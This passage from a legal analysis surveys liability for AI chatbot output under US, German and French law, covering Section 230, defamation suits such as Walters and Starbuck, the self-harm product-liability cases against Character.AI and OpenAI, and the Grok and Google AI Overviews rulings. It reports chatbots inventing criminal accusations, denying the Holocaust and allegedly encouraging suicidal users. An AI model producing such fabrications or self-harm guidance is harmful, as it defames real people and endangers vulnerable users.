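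However, the judge assumed for that ruling that the victims' account was true, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. On 11 June 2026 he dismissed the case for a different reason. If Meta had helped to write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with buying shares, and a federal securities law bars such claims under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground in July. The dismissals didn't reject the reasoning about Section 230, but they make an appeal court less likely to review it soon.

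*Ryan* is compatible with *Bouck* because a moderation classifier decides whether other people's posts stay up but doesn't write them. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide to these cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the *Ryan* court found no authority for denying protection to a platform because it moderates with AI.

In *Anderson*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression. This conflicts directly with *Patterson*, in which a New York state court treated recommendations as an editorial function that Section 230 protects. The conflict matters less than it may seem for sentences a chatbot composes, because under *Anderson* they would surely also count as the company's expression, and *Patterson*'s protection for choosing among other people's posts wouldn't automatically extend to writing new ones. It could matter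 more for an assistant that mainly selects and quotes web pages.

Nolan found no Section 230 ruling on AI-generated content in October 2025, and Crowell & Moring still described the question as one of first impression in August 2026. Two pending suits could lead to a ruling. OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a teenager's suicide. In a suit against xAI, three teenagers from Tennessee say that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects that case to test the statute. A ruling about images wouldn't settle every question about text, but images and text both raise the question of who creates a model's output.

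### Why companies often leave Section 230 out

OpenAI argued in November 2025 that Section 230 barred the Raine family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Tran's statement in April 2026 that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text was therefore too strong. But companies have not raised the defence in several important cases, and they have good reasons to avoid it.

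The simplest reason for a company not to invoke Section 230 is that it may be able to win without it. OpenAI defeated the defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* on ordinary defamation law and so avoided the risk of an unfavourable precedent. Tran argues that if a court decided that AI output wasn't speech, companies could lose the protection of both Section 230 and the First Amendment. That overstates the connection, because Section 230 refers to "information" rather than speech. A court could deny free-speech protection and still find that the information came from someone else.

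To use Section 230, a developer has to say that the text came from another provider, which largely conflicts with claiming the text as its own protected speech. US procedure allows a defendant to make both arguments, but a judge may use one against the other. In *Anderson*, the court relied on a Supreme Court decision about platforms' free-speech rights to conclude that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them.

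Claimants have also framed their cases to avoid Section 230. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), from another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, describes a shift towards claims about design, safety features and foreseeable risks, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against Character Technologies, told Nolan that the company hadn't invoked Section 230, and he took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence. Furlong was on the opposing side, and the way the family framed its claims explains the company's choice at least as well.

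Section 230 has also become less useful as an early defence. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects this defence. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Cope (2026) criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* for making early dismissal harder. A company that loses the argument may now have to litigate for years before an appeal court considers it.

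### Is chatbot output protected speech?

One First Amendment argument is that the output is the company's own speech. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's ranking of websites as a protected opinion about their importance. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) describes how the ruling likened an algorithm's results to a newspaper's editorial judgement. An AI developer also makes editorial choices, for example through post-training and system prompts. But these choices shape the model's general tendencies, while a claimant usually complains about a particular sentence that nobody at the company has seen.

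A second argument relies on the rights of the output's readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political material from abroad without first having to ask the post office for it. By analogy, a user could have a right to receive a chatbot's answer even if the model has no rights and the developer didn't choose the words. This argument doesn't require identifying a speaker, but it fits a government ban on chatbot answers better than a lawsuit by someone harmed by a false answer.

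Some scholars argue instead that there is no speech to protect. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) summarises a proposal by Austin and Levy that speech requires "speech certainty", meaning that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. A programmer can know what a conventional program will display, but an engineer who trains a language model can't know what it will write to each user. Hilbert questions whether human speech meets this test, since brain activity often precedes a person's awareness of deciding to act. The test could also exclude some computer-generated art whose creators deliberately leave the result to chance.

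Courts haven't chosen between these views. The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" at an early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech organisation FIRE supported taking the issue to a higher court in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

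AI companies may get neither Section 230 nor First Amendment protection. In *Meta v. Bonta* (August 2026), a federal judge in California ruled that personalised social media feeds aren't the platforms' protected speech, because they mainly reflect users' interests. The case is on appeal. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026) warns that features that generate new text might lose both protections. The risk is real, but the ruling is weak evidence for it, because the judge didn't discuss Section 230 and a feed that passes on other people's videos is quite different from a chatbot that generates its own text.

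Even if AI companies won completely on the First Amendment, it would protect them less than Section 230 does. Defamation, true threats and incitement remain unlawful even if the output counts as speech, although claimants have to meet constitutional standards of proof. The First Amendment would matter most when output is hateful but lawful, or when a claimant blames a product's design for harm caused by its words.

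### Bills on immunity and state law

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hawley has continued to call for the full repeal of Section 230. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have either excluded AI from Section 230 or granted it special immunity.

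Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because courts should be able to consider the user's role and the developer's safeguards. Brown also argues that the legal risk could drive smaller companies out of the market. A broad exclusion could also remove protection from companies that use AI only to moderate other people's posts, as in *Ryan*. But if courts follow *Bouck*, text that a model composes already falls outside the statute, so an exclusion limited to that text would change little.

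The White House has focused on state laws. Executive Order 14365 set out plans to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework asking Congress to replace state rules on AI development with a single national standard. Under its proposals, states could not hold a developer liable when someone else used its model to break the law, but they could keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. An executive order can't repeal state law, and Congress does not appear to have enacted the recommended standard, so state defamation and injury law still applies to AI companies.

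The proposed rule would help developers more when a third party has misused the model. If a user tricks a chatbot into writing threats and sends them to a former partner, the developer could point to that misuse. If the chatbot invents a criminal record for someone in reply to an innocent question, the rule would offer the developer little help because no third party has done anything unlawful.

Many cases would fall between these two. Tran gives the example of California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. A company without such procedures breaks the law whatever its users do. A company could more easily challenge a broader duty to monitor conversations and adapt safeguards over time as punishment for its users' behaviour. Tran therefore expects that states would write narrower laws if Congress adopted the rule.

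## What must a claimant prove in a US court?

To win damages for something a chatbot wrote, a claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the words caused a kind of harm the law recognises. Insults and slurs rarely cause such harm, so the leading cases concern false accusations and suicide. As of early December 2026, no US trial appears to have ended with a developer held liable for text its chatbot wrote.

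### The elements of defamation

Defamation is the claim that best fits a single bad sentence. The details vary between states, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

- The statement is false, damages the claimant's reputation and reads as fact rather than opinion or invention.
- Someone other than the claimant received it. Lawyers call this publication, and one reader is enough.
- The defendant was at fault. For private people, the minimum is usually negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care about whether the statement was true. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
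- The claimant suffered harm. Some states presume harm from certain serious accusations. Tennessee requires proof, but accepts emotional distress.

Publication is harder to prove for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because the model generates a new answer each time. If a teacher asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he was convicted of theft, he has no claim unless someone else received a similar answer.

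### Why OpenAI won *Walters*

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The real lawsuit didn't mention him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 Georgia judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence.

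She gave three reasons, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had been warned repeatedly about errors. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. Within 90 minutes he found that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

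Second, Walters couldn't prove fault. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, because OpenAI knew it would sometimes produce false statements. Cason replied that this rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", since no amount of care could satisfy it. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. Cason also ruled that he was a public figure and found no actual malice by OpenAI, relying on the company's warnings and its work to reduce errors. Walters didn't challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that this work was industry-leading.

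Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. He couldn't claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Most of these facts could be different in another case. Someone checking a prospective landlord may know nothing about chatbot errors and may reject the flat because of an invented conviction. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the outcome encourages companies to disclose their products' weaknesses. But readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt, and people who hear the accusation from a user may never see the warning. As Eric Goldman's blog points out, if such disclaimers always defeated liability, nobody could win a suit of this kind.

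### Why *Starbuck* can proceed

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October. They included accusations of rape and claims that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements were true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

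The early stage of the case explains much of the difference from *Walters*. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the claimant's account is true, and in Delaware the case can continue if the claimant could possibly succeed. Google relied on its warnings to users, but the complaint didn't mention them, so Adams couldn't tell how they were worded or who had seen them. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

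To show publication, Starbuck described two strangers who had approached him. One asked whether assault allegations against him were true, and the other believed he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer conceded that finding these people might be difficult. Adams accepted Starbuck's fear of an attack on himself or his family as sufficient harm under the law of either Delaware or Tennessee, where Starbuck lives.

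All 22 statements in Starbuck's suit against Google date from 2025. In 2023, Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that Google could be liable for Bard's statements, but Adams considered the episode only as possible evidence of what Google knew.

Other disputes have ended or stalled before any court settled these questions. Starbuck also sued Meta in April 2025 and dropped the case within months. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and the court sent the case to private arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

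### Fault when no person wrote the words

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses a 1983 Georgia case to show that a company can be liable for defamation even when nobody meant to write the words. A telephone directory had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Building on work by Eugene Volokh, Dickinson identifies two ways a developer could be at fault. It could release a model with a defective design when a better one was available, or it could learn of a false statement and keep publishing it despite having a chance to correct it.

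The second way matters most to public figures. They have to prove what somebody knew, and nobody at the company has seen an accusation before the chatbot invents it. Courts also require the guilty state of mind to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, so knowledge scattered across a large company isn't enough. A complaint can supply the missing knowledge if it reaches those people and the chatbot then repeats the statement.

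Starbuck complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after the letters. But the court hasn't seen the letters, so it doesn't know which falsehoods they identified. Adams held that the letters might have described the same accusations and reached the right people, which was enough for now. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

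Notice is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to an article, because a newspaper can delete a false sentence, while a model can produce the same accusation in new words or invent a different one. Google wouldn't learn from a letter about the Capitol riot that its chatbot would later invent a shooting. But after repeated complaints that a chatbot had invented crimes about someone, it might be reckless to let it keep describing that person's criminal record.

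A company can respond to a false statement about someone by blocking answers about that person, correcting the sources the model searches or training it further. Blocking is crude because it also affects everyone else with the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write the name Brian Hood, which belongs to an Australian mayor it had falsely said was imprisoned for bribery. Whether a company had a real chance to correct an error will therefore depend on which fixes were technically possible and how much useful output they would have removed.

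### The chatbot as a witness

Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's output about itself. According to his complaint, it generated text stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people whose politics its executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a tool that, by his own account, constantly made things up.

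Adams allowed both statements to support the complaint. She reasoned that Google's AI might be able to track its users and examine its own design, and that she couldn't assume at this stage that Starbuck had manipulated it.

That reading assumes too much about how a language model works. A model can produce a confession because a confession is a likely continuation of an accusing prompt. Ordinary training doesn't give it access to company logs or executives' motives. The precise user count could come from a real database if Google had connected the tool to one, but it could equally be another invention. Google's records can settle the question during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Until then, the statements are poor evidence of why the chatbot wrote them, though they are good evidence of what it writes.

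### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm. The duty usually covers only risks that the company could foresee. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the breach.

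Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A product can be defective because it differs from its intended design, the design itself is unsafe, or it lacks an adequate warning. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. Dickinson notes that this requirement makes supposedly strict liability resemble negligence.

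California, where much of the litigation against OpenAI takes place, is more favourable to claimants. They can show either that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

These rules developed mainly for physical injuries. Many states restrict negligence claims for emotional distress alone, so if a chatbot called a customer a racial slur, the customer would struggle to recover damages even if the deployer had been careless. Cases over suicide and self-harm have gone further, partly because they involve physical injury.

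### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the self-harm cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

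That distinction has influenced how lawyers write complaints. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), claimants now challenge guardrails, default settings, emergency procedures and marketing, while companies reply that the claims are really about speech. The distinction is hard to draw for toxic output. Omitting a moderation classifier, for example, is a design choice, but it affects only which words reach the user.

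In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits by several families over teenagers' suicides, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). *Garcia* therefore won't lead to a ruling from a higher court, and no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused a death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports their claim that OpenAI could already block conversations and did so for requests for copyrighted material but not for self-harm. If this is true, the family can point to an alternative design that OpenAI had already built. OpenAI has blamed Adam's misuse of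 ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, which makes causation central to the dispute.

The case is now part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, twelve suits that a California court combined in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight suits that the claimants' lawyers described in their request involved deaths, and two of those who died were minors.

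By late July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, Swift reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 4 August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT was defective in Adam's case.

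None of these suits is about slurs. In a closer case, a woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary measure against an immediate danger and didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for the abuse.

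### How technical choices become evidence

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argued that liability for a model's output depends closely on the technical details of its design. Claimants can obtain many of those details through discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments among the records that companies may have to produce, even in cases they eventually win.

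Good test results help a company argue that it took reasonable care, while bad results show that it knew about a problem before release. Testing less to avoid bad results would be a poor defence, since a claimant could present the lack of testing as the breach. In *Walters*, OpenAI won partly because it could show that it had worked to reduce errors.

Comparisons between products could help a claimant prove that a safer design was feasible. Peart and colleagues gave six models the same five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either in one message or spread across a long conversation about everyday tasks. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met standards set by mental health support workers in 3% to 6% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met them in 59% to 87%.

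A claimant could argue that if one developer can do this, others can too, but the comparison would be weak evidence about *Raine* because the two Claude models came out after Adam's death. A claimant has to show that a safer design was available at the time and would have changed the outcome for a particular person. Courts generally don't admit improvements a company makes after an injury as proof of negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from fixing things, although California does allow them in strict liability cases.

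Moderation records may be the most damaging evidence. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Most flags can be wrong when the harm is rare, but hundreds from one user are much harder to dismiss as chance than a single flag, even though a classifier may repeat the same mistake. The claimant would still have to show what the company should have done in response, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person.

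Complaints serve a similar purpose in negligence and defamation cases. A deployer that receives three reports of racist answers from its chatbot and leaves the settings unchanged will find it difficult to argue that a fourth such answer was unforeseeable. A dated record of each report and the action taken could therefore be evidence for or against the company, depending on how carefully it responded.

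Courts also look at what the rest of the industry does, but common practice isn't a complete defence. Dickinson cites the 1932 ruling *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Learned Hand warned that a whole industry may lag in adopting available safety devices. This matters for AI because a few companies largely set the standards by which courts might judge them.

Dickinson thinks existing law can handle cases where nobody can explain a model's error. One option is *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that normally happens only through carelessness, such as the barrel of flour that fell on a pedestrian in the original case. The doctrine fits toxic output badly because even a carefully trained model can occasionally produce a slur.

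He also mentions a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis to compare the harm an AI system causes with the average harm caused by all the people and machines that do the same task. A customer service chatbot that insulted people less often than human staff would do well on that test, but it might do much worse if other companies' chatbots almost never insulted anyone, since they count towards the average.

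### Is failing to filter scraped text negligent?

The argument for liability is that developers know web text contains abuse and that models imitate it. Filters are widely available, so a developer who trains on raw web text seems to have ignored an obvious precaution if the model then produces abuse.

Learned Hand's best-known formula offers a way to test this. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if

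B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. No filter removes the whole risk, so for a filter the comparison becomes

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

P₀ is the probability of harm with the developer's other safeguards in place, and P₁ is the probability of harm if the developer also filters the training text.

Experiments give conflicting evidence about P₀ − P₁, the reduction in risk from filtering. Longpre and colleagues found that strict filtering roughly halved toxic output from a base model, so the difference was large and positive. Li and colleagues found that after preference training, a small model whose training data included 4chan posts was less toxic than one whose data didn't. If that result held for a commercial assistant, P₀ − P₁ would be negative, and filtering would be the wrong precaution however small its burden.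 That burden includes more than computing time, because filtering can also remove harmless text about minorities and make a model worse at recognising abuse.

This conflict makes it hard to call a lack of filtering negligent in itself. A developer could reasonably keep some toxic text and rely on post-training and moderation. A claimant has a stronger argument against a developer that releases a base model for direct public use without training it further to reduce toxicity, because the evidence that filtering helps base models is fairly consistent. The argument is also stronger if the developer never tested whether its other safeguards worked.

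Causation would also be hard to prove. The claimant would have to show that the model would probably not have written the harmful text if the developer had filtered the training data. Retraining a large model to test this would be extremely expensive, and methods that trace output to training text give only estimates. The harmful text may also have a more direct cause than the training data. In the Grok episode, xAI blamed an instruction to match the tone of a thread, which would have been much easier to remove than toxic pages in the training data.

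Even a perfect toxicity filter would prevent little defamation, because false accusations can be politely worded and a model can invent new ones. A claimant would usually do better to argue that the developer released a system without adequate testing or ignored complaints about it, and to cite the lack of filtering as supporting evidence.

### Enforcement by states and the FTC

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, which generally ban unfair or deceptive business practices. They usually don't need to prove that a particular sentence injured a particular person, so they can challenge a company's general practices. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. The accusations in these suits have not been proven in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling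 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the accusations resemble those in the states' recently settled litigation against Meta.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban nationally. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important to them. A developer that advertised a children's chatbot as free of hateful language when its own tests showed otherwise could break this rule even if no user was physically harmed. So could a developer that falsely claimed to have filtered its training data.

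Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under FTC policy since 1980, emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, so offensive output alone would rarely qualify.

The commission has also shown some reluctance to hold a developer responsible for what users might do with its output. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The commission has paid more attention to child safety. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Those orders were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

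Florida's attorney general is pressing for a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such a law could apply when a chatbot helps a user write criminal threats, but it wouldn't cover most hateful output, because that output isn't a crime.

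## What do European, British and Chinese law require?

Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred are crimes in several European countries, so a chatbot can produce text that is illegal there but lawful in the United States. German courts have ordered Google and xAI to stop repeating false statements their systems generated. EU statutes require developers to document their models and manage certain risks, but none bans output merely for being rude. The UK's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. China regulates both training text and output, and sets numerical limits for each.

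### When hateful output is a crime

A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It also covers denial of genocide when the denial is likely to stir up such hatred. National laws differ in their details:

- In Germany, inciting hatred or publicly denying the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the peace carries up to five years in prison. Glorifying Nazi rule can carry up to three, and even a plain insult can be an offence.
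- In France, publicly denying the Holocaust carries up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.
- The UK has no specific offence of Holocaust denial, but it is a crime to use threatening, abusive or insulting words to stir up racial hatred.

In Germany, a person who deliberately posted something like Grok's praise of Hitler could face prosecution.

These offences generally depend on what someone intended or knew, which makes them difficult to apply to a chatbot's output. A model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors have to look at the user who asked for the text and published it, or at managers who knew about it and left it online. Most of the offences also require some kind of publicity, so a reply that only one user sees is less likely to qualify than a post on X.

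A polite paragraph denying that the Nazis used gas chambers would probably get a toxicity score close to zero, even though such a denial can be a crime.

### The proceedings over Grok

Grok produced a denial of this kind in November 2025, when it replied in French to a post by a convicted Holocaust denier and described the gas chambers at Auschwitz as designed for disinfection against typhus. The posts stayed online for three days and had more than a million views, according to Israel National News, which cites the Guardian. Grok later posted that its reply had been wrong and pointed to the evidence of mass murder, according to Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X over child sexual abuse images*.

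Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms. They expanded the investigation to cover the Holocaust denial in November 2025 and sexual deepfakes made with Grok in January 2026, then raided X's French offices in February, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors investigate X over algorithm manipulation and Grok-generated harmful content*. X has denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, but neither appeared, Euronews (2026) reports.

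In May 2026 the prosecutors sought charges against Musk and X, including complicity in the denial of crimes against humanity in Grok's posts, according to Newsday (2026). In the French system, an investigating magistrate decides whether to bring the charges. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether anyone committed a crime through Grok's posts.

Complicity requires that the accomplice helped knowingly. Probably nobody at xAI knew about the reply before Grok posted it. The prosecution may have a stronger case about the three days that followed, if it can show that someone with the power to delete the posts had seen them.

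Other official action over Grok has mostly concerned different problems. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation into X over the systemic risks Grok poses, after an outcry mainly about sexual images. GBH's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation into child abuse images* (2026) reports that Britain's data protection regulator is examining how X and xAI handled personal data when they built and released Grok. Opening an investigation doesn't mean a company broke the law.

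### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Civil courts have acted faster than prosecutors, partly because a German court can ban a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The most important decision so far concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results.

In January 2026, someone searched for the online bookshop Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices, listing subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. The model had apparently confused the shop's owner, a Munich publisher, with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

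The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the companies used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. When Google asked for more information on 24 February, the companies were already taking the matter to court.

The official German text of the ruling is dated 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), but news reports differ on the date. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) put the decision on Friday 12 June, the day the article was published, but the ruling had only reached the news in June.

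German law separates people who infringe someone's rights through their own conduct from those who merely contribute to another person's infringement. Courts had put search engines in the second group, which meant that they had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. For AI Overviews, the court put Google in the first group. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) gives several reasons:

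- The overview answered the question in its own words and arranged the material under its own headings, such as "What You Can Do".
- It contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- The web would be unusable without search engines, which is why courts had spared them from checking every page. People can manage without AI Overviews, because the links already make the web usable.
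- Google can't easily investigate whether a stranger's website is telling the truth, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it summarises.
- If Google weren't responsible, nobody would be. The websites had never made the accusations, so the publishers couldn't sue them.

The second reason resembles the American reasoning in *Bouck*, where the judge asked who had created the unlawful part of an advertisement. In its last reason, the court adopted Eugene Volokh's objection to immunity for chatbots.

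Google argued that informed users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied with a press-law rule about people who read only the front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside would correct the impression. The overview also made a complete statement, with no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This differs sharply from *Walters*, where warnings about errors helped OpenAI win.

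The court didn't decide whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice. It thought a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this refusal could matter more to search companies than the finding that the text was Google's own. A company that receives a complaint would have to compare the answer with its sources, even if nothing looks wrong at first glance.

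Google also said that its system had since learned to write a different text. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. The court found this insufficient, noting that nobody could reliably rule out a recurrence.

The Munich court classed the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions strongly, even unreasonable ones, but the protection failed here mainly because the opinion rested on an invented connection with other companies. The court also gave the protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it as a conviction, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). If other courts accept that argument, a company would have a weaker free-speech defence for its chatbot's insults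 than a person would have for the same words.

The court rejected two of the publishers' objections. One was to a claim about their work with a debt collection agency. The publishers failed to prove that the claim was false, and the court thought it too mild to make Google prove that it was true. The other was to a claim about selling subscriptions in an unethical manner. The overview had said this about "a known scheme", and the court held that readers could at most infer that it meant the publishers. Google has to pay 80% of the costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

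The ruling is provisional and awards no damages, which in Germany would normally require proof of at least negligence. Google said it would appeal, but no appeal decision appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, can't hear appeals in proceedings for provisional orders, so this case will end at the regional appeal court unless the publishers also bring a full lawsuit.

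### The Hamburg order and a disagreement in Berlin

Eight months earlier, a Hamburg court had reached a similar decision about Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. It included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that the federal government provided a large share of its money. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

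The court banned the statement on 23 September 2025. Its order, LG Hamburg (2025), is only a few paragraphs long and holds that AI authorship makes no difference. Grok presents its answers as based on facts, so users will take them particularly seriously. xAI had adopted the statement as its own by displaying it on an account that it operates. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true, but submitted nothing. In the United States, Campact would generally have had to prove that the claim was false.

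This case was easier than most. The post was public, in German and about a German organisation, and Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court relied on these features to establish jurisdiction. xAI's silence makes the order weak evidence of how a contested case would end. The order is also provisional, so xAI could still challenge it, and the main proceedings were pending when heise online reported on the case. No later ruling seems to have been published.

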